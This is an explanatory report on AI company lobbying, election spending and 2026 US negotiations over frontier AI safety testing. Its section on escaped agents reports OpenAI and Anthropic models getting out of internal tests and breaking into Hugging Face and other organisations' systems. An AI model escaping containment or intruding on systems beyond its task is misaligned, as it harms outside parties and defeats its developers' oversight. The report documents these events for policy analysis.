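# Lobbying and negotiation between AI companies and governments, and whether a deal on frontier AI safety is feasible

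## Who is negotiating, over what, and how they came to the table

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks on their own. The companies that train them are called frontier developers, or labs. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Since 2023 the labs have been bargaining with governments, above all the US government, over what labs must do to keep these models safe. They lobby over proposed laws, sign pledges, and negotiate over who may inspect a model before its public release. By December 2026 this had produced many pledges and a voluntary federal testing scheme, but no federal law on the safety of frontier models.

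### The harms at issue

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants compulsory testing for the four dangers he sets out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. This list reasonably summarizes what the talks are about. A model could find weaknesses in software and break in, or help a criminal do so. It could also coach someone without training through making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot reliably stop it. Automated research is included mainly because it could speed up the other dangers. If AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones (recursive self-improvement), people may have little time to notice that something has gone wrong.

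The evidence for the four is uneven, with the most for cyberattack. On biology, BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary, records that developers added safeguards to several models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is weaker evidence than a finding that the models did help. On automated research, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Writing code is a large part of AI research, but not all of it.

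### Why governments depend on the companies

Officials learn about these dangers mostly from the companies that would pay for preventing them. The nations that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 commissioned a regular review of the science. The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), with contributions from over 100 experts, found that much of what developers know about their products is proprietary. It also found that commercial considerations make it hard for developers to share how they build models or assess risks. The report calls the result an "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts early may write a useless or harmful rule, while one that waits for firm evidence may leave the public exposed.

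Amodei similarly says that Anthropic asked only for disclosure laws in 2025 because nobody could yet say what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. That reasoning also suited Anthropic's commercial interests, since it sells models. Amodei now writes that the risks are "clearly here" and that disclosure is no longer enough.

Governments have their own testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre got access to early versions of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI because the companies agreed to it in May 2026, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports that tests before release do not always predict how a model will behave afterwards,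 and that few jurisdictions have begun to put risk management into law.

### The parties

All the labs want to keep building and selling models. Beyond that they disagree, sometimes bitterly. Anthropic wants substantial regulation. Amodei proposes a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse a model's release. OpenAI and Google have welcomed voluntary federal testing. When the testing began, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, spoke of developing safety frameworks "through democratic institutions" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*), but that wording commits the company to little. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety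 Promises*.

Nvidia is at the table because it designs the chips on which labs train their models, so it gains when they train more, and because American export controls (legal limits on selling technology abroad) affect its sales to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, sat beside President Trump at a White House meeting on AI safety in September 2026 and said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called this line the day's credo.

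The White House wants to stay ahead of China and also to keep dangerous hacking tools away from American banks and power grids. These aims conflict. In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an order on AI testing because it might hinder America's lead, then in June he signed a version that made participation voluntary for companies. The White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", O'Brien reported. But the administration has exercised some oversight. That same summer, Nolan recounts, Anthropic had to suspend two new models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials assessed its capabilities.

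Congress could write the binding rules that the White House has so far avoided. It could also override, or "preempt", state laws on the same matter. Some members think the country has lost time. Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed Trump's June order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Trump had repealed many of President Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office.

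California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, with Anthropic's support, without waiting for Congress. A federal statute could either build on these laws or override them. The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act began on 2 August 2026.

Outside safety groups generally want governments to move faster. For example, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the hacking ability of AI models as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Other outsiders worry that the government will misuse its power. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute told O'Brien that the June order gave the director of the National Security Agency so much discretion over which models to examine that officials could "weaponize" it against a company they were fighting.

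### Three kinds of deal

People who argue about whether a deal on AI safety is possible often have different deals in mind.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government that no law obliges it to keep. The promises that labs made to Biden's White House in 2023 were voluntary, as is the accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026, which Trump described as "morally binding". Testing under the June 2026 presidential order is also voluntary, because a lab may decline to take part. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment mostly risks its reputation and the goodwill of officials.

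A binding law on testing and audits would make outside examination compulsory. Under Amodei's version, a developer whose model exceeded a set threshold of computing power would have to submit it to a qualified third party, and the government could block its release if the results were bad enough. The examiner might be a public agency or a private body that the government licenses and inspects. Such a law would govern whether a model can be released. It would not directly limit how fast the company builds the next one, although a blocked release would slow the company down.

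An enforceable limit on pace would restrict how fast frontier AI advances without stopping it, an approach known in this debate as pacing. In July 2026, staff from rival labs asked Washington to help develop the means for pacing, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for it. Experts told Nolan that no lab can credibly slow down alone, since it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals.

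The three differ in how many people have to agree. A voluntary commitment needs only a willing company and a willing official. A federal law needs majorities in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. A limit on pace needs the leading labs to accept it together and some way to check that they comply, and it immediately raises the question of what China would do.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

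On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to sell to the public because it was too good at hacking. The company instead gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, along with more than 40 further organisations and up to $100 million in free use. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not one of the partners, thought the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

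When a company says its product is too dangerous to sell, the claim also advertises the product, so outside tests matter. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, described a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

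A wider review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), pooled about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. It was less certain about the model's ability to find flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the count of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for extensive searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a program that experts had already checked closely with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The jump was real, but the evidence for it is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

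Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to warn them about the risks of Anthropic's model. A White House adviser confirmed this on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei, although the government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its software for all lawful purposes. Asked about the meeting, Trump said "I have no idea". One official complained in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic was using its "Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and added that it was working. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive,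 White House Says* (2026) reports that the White House promised similar conversations with other AI companies.

### The escaped agents

Mythos Preview made officials think about who might get hold of a powerful model. Events that summer also raised the worry that the company holding the model might not fully control it.

On 16 July Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent (a system that carries out a chain of actions by itself). It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible and had got out of an internal test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).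 Outsiders pressed for details. The company promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest cases dating from April. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that two of the three had not previously detected anything. They found out because Anthropic checked and told them, a clear example of how much outsiders depend on the companies for information.

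Anonymous sources told Mills (2026), writing in *Scoop*, that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused any outside harm. Still, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models. Some at OpenAI regarded the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off, but other executives and safety researchers in the industry had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour. According to Mills, the incidents led top executives to call for a slowdown and firmer regulation.

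The September accord followed within days. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Main events, July 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Meta, Google, OpenAI and other companies make voluntary safety commitments to Biden's White House.
- September 2023: Nvidia, IBM, Adobe and five more companies join them, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.
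- November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI safety summit.
- January 2025: Trump returns to office and repeals many of Biden's AI rules.
- 2025: California and New York pass transparency laws for frontier developers; Illinois follows in 2026.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts access to it.
- 17 April 2026: Wiles and Bessent meet Amodei at the White House.
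- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an order creating voluntary federal testing of up to 30 days before release.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face.
- 28 July 2026: Employees of rival labs publish "Pacing the Frontier", their request for tools to slow development.
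- 30 July 2026: Anthropic discloses that its models entered three organisations' systems.
- 2 August 2026: The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act begin.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force on AI, as the Washington Examiner reported.
- November 2026: Amodei outlines a federal law for frontier labs in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.
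- 4 December 2026: Bloomberg reports that the European Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

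## How AI companies lobby: disclosed spending and campaign money

AI companies pay lobbyists to talk to officials, and the companies, their executives and their investors also pay for election advertising. Lobbying and election spending fall under different disclosure laws, but the public records for both show much more about how much a company spent than about what it asked for.

### What a lobbying report contains

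Companies and other clients pay lobbyists to contact lawmakers or officials about government decisions. Some lobbyists are on the company's staff, and others work for outside firms with many clients. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies with staff lobbyists, and the outside firms, to register and file quarterly reports. The reports cover who lobbied, for whom, on what and at what cost, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, an index of the filings.

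Anthropic's lobbying report for the second quarter of 2026 is typical. The company spent nearly $2 million and listed subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Its lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

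The law does not require a company to disclose which lawmakers its lobbyists met or what the lobbyists asked for. Anthropic's filing therefore shows that the company lobbied on safety standards, but not whether it wanted stricter or looser ones. A company also does not have to divide its spending by subject. If it spends $2 million and lists chips, copyright and AI safety, outsiders cannot tell how much it spent on safety.

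Some contacts are even harder to trace. An employee generally has to register only if lobbying takes at least a fifth of their working time over three months. A chief executive can easily stay below that and still see the most senior people in government, as Amodei did at the White House in April. The reports also usually leave out advertising aimed at the public and grants to researchers. They don't cover lobbying in Brussels or, as Fortune (2026) noted, lobbying of state governments, which have been passing most of the American rules on frontier AI.

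Companies also lobby through trade associations, which collect dues from many members and file reports under their own names. A company could publicly support a rule while its association fought it, and the filings alone would not show this conflict.

### Lobbying spending in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm.

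The AI labs' lobbying spending has grown quickly from a small base. Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbyists in 2023, its first year of lobbying (Washington Examiner, *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*). Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's quarterly spending rose from $360,000 to $1.6 million and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) describes these figures as records for both companies. Meta's spending fell from $7.1 million in the first quarter to just under $6 million in each of the next two.

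At least some of this money went to issues other than safety rules. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon lasted much of the year. Stan reported that the two labs also told Congress they had lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. Meta has its social media business to defend. Some of the third quarter's lobbying probably concerned safety, including the labs' talks about relief from antitrust law, but it is impossible to tell from the totals how much.

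Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together hired 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, slightly more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Alphabet had 88 and Meta 86. Thirty of the 307 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

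These sums are still modest by Washington's standards. Organisations reported $5.33 billion of federal lobbying in 2025, by LegiList's count. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would together spend about $30 million a year, roughly 0.6% of that total. Most of the people who lobby on AI do not work for AI companies. More than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, reported working on AI at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Software and services companies accounted for only 30% of them, and the rest included lobbyists for health care, media, finance and defence companies.

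### Why the lobbying totals do not match

These figures are hard to combine into a single series because they are inconsistent. If $7.5 million was 23% more than the second-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, that total was about $6.1 million. But Stan's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.42 million.

Double counting may explain the gap. When a company hires an outside firm, both file a report. LegiList notes that the company's total should already include what it paid the firm, so adding the two reports counts that money twice. Late or corrected filings could also explain some of the gap.

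Bloomberg Government uses a different measure, the income lobbyists received for AI-related work from clients of every kind. *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts this at almost $130 million for 2025, with a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, 36% above the same quarter of 2025. That implies about $39 million in early 2025, which is more than the supposed fourth-quarter record. The two analyses evidently used different methods, even though both came from Bloomberg Government. Growth rates within one analysis are therefore reasonably informative, but comparisons between analyses are not.

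### How money gets from a donor to an advertisement

Besides lobbying officials in office, the AI industry spends money to influence elections, mostly through super PACs. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission.

However, the donor on the form can be another organisation. Many nonprofits do not have to publish their donors' names, so a person can give to a nonprofit, which gives to a super PAC, which buys the advertisement. The public sees only the nonprofit's name as the donor. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses the common term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from.

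Two rival super PAC networks dominated AI campaign spending in 2026. Leading the Future began in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Leading the Future supports Democrats through one super PAC, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. Public First, which started some months later to oppose it, also has two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

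Anthropic's support for Public First shows that political money can be hard to follow even when a company is fairly open about it. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a related nonprofit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the group from using the gift on elections. Amodei separately gave the network $1 million. A restricted gift still helps a political network because it covers staff and policy work that would otherwise use up unrestricted money. Public First's super PACs had spent $3.48 million of unrestricted money by May without its source becoming public, according to a forum post, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*.

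Leading the Future names large donors, but Sledge found that it had routed more than $30 million in spending through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

The election totals are even harder to compare than the lobbying totals. The largest widely used figure, $250 million, comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) and includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than the AI industry did. Sataua's total for AI alone comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that Molly White also runs.

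| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center | Over $180 million | Gifts from AI developers and a few individuals to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups, published in September 2026 |
| Issue One | Over $190 million | Money that big technology companies had put into their super PACs by April 2026 |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries |
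| Sataua | $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle |
| White | $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together |

Campaign Legal Center's $180 million figure covers donations, while Sataua's $79 million covers super PAC spending on congressional races. Some of the difference went to other purposes, such as the Florida governor's race or Public First Action's policy work, and some was left unspent. Transfers can also be counted twice, because when Leading the Future passes money to American Mission, both committees report receiving it. Totals can differ even for a single race. For one New York primary, Sataua's figures for the two networks add up to about $23 million, while Sledge reports $21.3 million.

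### What the rival networks wanted

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. In its February announcement, Anthropic said that Public First Action "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", as WYSU (2026) reported. Both groups accept some rules, such as protections for children online. They mostly disagree about whether Congress should override state laws, and what the states should get in return.

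Their advertisements often had little to do with this. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House, a "MAGA warrior". It did not explicitly mention AI, and referred only to Gober's support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination, but people who voted for him after seeing the advertisement were not expressing a view on preemption.

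Both networks were copying the cryptocurrency industry's strategy, which is to publicly punish a few opponents and give smaller sums to many likely winners in both parties. Other politicians then see that they might lose their seats if they oppose the industry. In 2024 the industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto, and claimed credit when he lost. White argued in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the AI super PACs mainly wanted to deter other politicians, since one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law.

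### How their candidates fared

Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries in March.

The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written New York's transparency law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so it is hard to see what warning other politicians were meant to take from the result.

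After that the industry became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. As of 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and held $34 million in cash. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout".

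The table sets out the main contested races in which Sataua and White found money from either network.

| Race | Network's money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | About $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from American Mission and an allied super PAC | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Nebraska Senate | About $274,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts beat Dan Osborn (independent) |
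| Florida, 25th district | About $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded to Sam Forstag (Democrat) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | Buckhout lost to Don Davis (Democrat) |
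| Colorado, 8th district | About $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Marques lost to Shomari Figures (Democrat) |

On this list, Leading the Future's side won one race out of four and Public First's side won two out of four. These are far too few races to show that one network was better at elections than the other. Party explains the results better than money does. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won all six contests between a Democrat and a Republican, in a year when they took control of Congress.

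AI money may have hurt Graham in South Carolina. Andrews attacked Graham over the support, using the nickname "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported.

A super PAC's win rate mostly reflects how cautiously it chose its races. Outside the primaries, most of the super PACs' money went to candidates who were almost certain to win anyway. Fairshake, for example, claims to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

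### What the money changed

There is little evidence that the election money changed who sits in Congress. The networks spent most in races where many others were also spending. Outside groups put more than $40 million into the New York primary, so we can't know how it would have gone without Leading the Future's $8.1 million. Fortune (2026) found that by June AI companies were getting "very little in return" across 35 elections. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

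The money drew attention to AI, which was not what Leading the Future wanted. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". After the June primaries, candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Deterrence is harder to judge, because a member of Congress who privately decides not to sponsor an AI bill, for fear of a multimillion-dollar campaign in the next primary, leaves no evidence. So the lack of visible effects is weak evidence that there were none. But the threat must have lost some force in November, when Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio despite $64 million of crypto spending. AI super PACs had copied the crypto industry's method, and Brown was the best-known politician the industry had helped unseat.

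The industry has had mixed results on policy. In 2025 Republicans tried to use their main budget bill to suspend state AI laws for a decade, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's light-touch policy. Bloomberg Government observed that only an act of Congress would make a national standard last beyond this administration. A year later, Congress has not passed one, Leading the Future has not won its central demand, and the state laws it opposes are still in force.

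Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry did better with the president. It says AI companies and executives gave generously to Trump's inauguration and causes from late 2024 and gained "clear 'returns'" in influence over policy. The timing fits, but Trump and his advisers already favoured light regulation and competition with China, so he might have signed the same orders without the donations. The gifts plausibly bought access but did not guarantee good treatment. Anthropic's lobbying budget more than quadrupled in the year to early 2026, and the Pentagon still declared it a supply chain risk.

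The new Congress will not sit until January 2027, so any effect of campaign spending on its votes is still to come. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

### Regulatory capture, in two versions

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or a law comes to serve the industry it should restrain. Critics accuse AI companies of two nearly opposite kinds of capture. In the first, companies use their money to block rules or make them ineffective. In the second, the leading companies ask for strict rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot.

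Campaign Legal Center argues that the very small group of companies and investors that stands to profit from AI can dominate the conversation about how to regulate it, because the public is large and unorganised and has no comparable budget. Lawmakers then hear mostly from the industry, it says, and know that a super PAC could spend against them. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

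That is an exaggeration. Public First outspent Leading the Future in the most expensive House primary of the year, to support a candidate who had written an AI safety law. Anthropic also spends more on lobbying than OpenAI does. The argument does fit the federal outcome, since lawmakers have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress and none has become a frontier safety law. But Congress fails to pass most bills on most subjects, so this is only modest evidence of capture.

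The charge that AI regulation would entrench large companies has mostly been aimed at Anthropic. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic from competition. If the government could block models that fail independent tests, every developer would have to pay for tests that Miller thinks only rich companies could afford. Complicated compliance rules would have a similar effect, he says, because a ten-person start-up can't hire the staff to follow them, as Anthropic can. If the rules also held back open-source models, which anyone can download and run, the businesses that use them would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. Miller compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that nobody could sell a cheap generic.

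The generic drug comparison is a good one, because incumbents in many industries have used safety rules this way. The ten-person start-up is its weak point, because a company that can afford to train a model above Amodei's computing threshold can probably afford to have someone examine it. California's transparency law similarly applies its heaviest duties only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's main rivals at the frontier, OpenAI, Google and Meta, could all pay for the tests, so the rule would not do much to protect Anthropic from them.

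Miller's point about open-source models is harder to answer. A developer can recall or restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. Any rule that lets the government reverse a release therefore burdens open models more, even if nobody intends it to. A lot would depend on where Congress set the threshold, whether it rose as computing became cheaper, and who paid the examiner. If a public agency did the testing for free, much of the complaint about cost would disappear.

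A rule can be good even if a company would profit from it. Compulsory testing might benefit Anthropic and still prevent a serious attack. The profit motive is a reason to read Anthropic's proposals closely, including its draft bill, which leaked in October.

### An interview study from 2024

Systematic research on regulatory capture in AI policy is limited, and the best-known study predates the super PACs. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asking which outcomes would count as capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how.

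The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. These worries are much closer to the blocking argument than to Miller's. The method they described most often was agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, came up in 13. Academic capture, such as influence over researchers through funding, came up in ten, and information management, or control over what policymakers learn, in nine. Officials' deference to the status of people in the industry and influence over the media came up in seven each.

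These counts show how many of the 17 experts raised each method, not how well it works. The sample is small, and the experts were reporting what they had seen or believed, with no independent measure to check them against. The study is still a useful corrective to the spending figures, because hardly any of the methods on its list, apart from advocacy, would appear in a lobbying report. For example, a company may be able to persuade officials to think about AI safety in its own terms without mentioning a bill.

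### The companies' reply

The industry's supporters defend their spending by arguing that fifty different state regimes would slow development and give China an advantage, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The argument has some merit, since a developer that sells the same model everywhere has to follow the strictest state's rules or keep track of all of them. But this is only a reason to have one set of national rules, and Leading the Future also wants those rules to be light.

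Anthropic defended its political spending in February by saying that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations opposed to regulation, and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. The other side was indeed already raising money, as Leading the Future had raised its first $100 million before Public First began operating. A company that publicly says it expects its whole industry to make dangerous products would also look odd if it left lobbying in Washington to its competitors.

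Officials need to hear from the people who build the models, because little of the relevant knowledge exists anywhere else, so banning these conversations would make the rules worse. A more promising remedy is for Congress to require companies to disclose which position they took on each bill. Outsiders could then check whether a lab that praises regulation in public also asks for it in private, which they can't do under current law.

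## The agreements reached in Washington in 2026

Most of what AI companies agreed to in 2026 is in writing, although lobbying reports show little of what the companies ask for. In June President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up voluntary testing of powerful models. In September six companies signed an accord on safety controls, and in December they accepted dates for the accord's first steps.

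The documents are good evidence of the terms, but accounts of who objected to what during the bargaining come largely from unnamed officials, or from law and lobbying firms repeating what they had heard.

### From the May draft to the June order

Several labs had agreed to early government testing before Trump signed anything. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a separate agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute, an office in Biden's Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and Google, Microsoft and xAI each made their own agreement with it in May 2026.

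The White House then tried to write a common procedure. The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

Those 60 days matter commercially because a new model is worth most while rivals have nothing as good. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known software flaws. A 90-day review would take up roughly two fifths of such a lead, and a 30-day review about a seventh.

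It is less clear who secured the reduction. The public explanation was that the draft might hurt American competitiveness. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) adds that Trump rejected the draft hours before the ceremony, "reportedly" after David Sacks raised concerns. BGR is a lobbying firm, and its account is second-hand. The account is plausible, since Sacks later praised the September accord for leaving responsibility with the companies, but it does not show that any lab asked him to intervene.

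Most of the order Trump signed is about defending computers. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own systems. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, had to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The order also promised help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which cannot afford large security teams.

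Another section told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It was aimed at criminals and fits poorly with a case like the Hugging Face break-in seven weeks later, when a developer's own models got out of a test.

### How a model goes through federal testing

The testing scheme is in one section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the official text of the order. Under this scheme, a developer finishing a model that it suspects is unusually good at hacking can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model".

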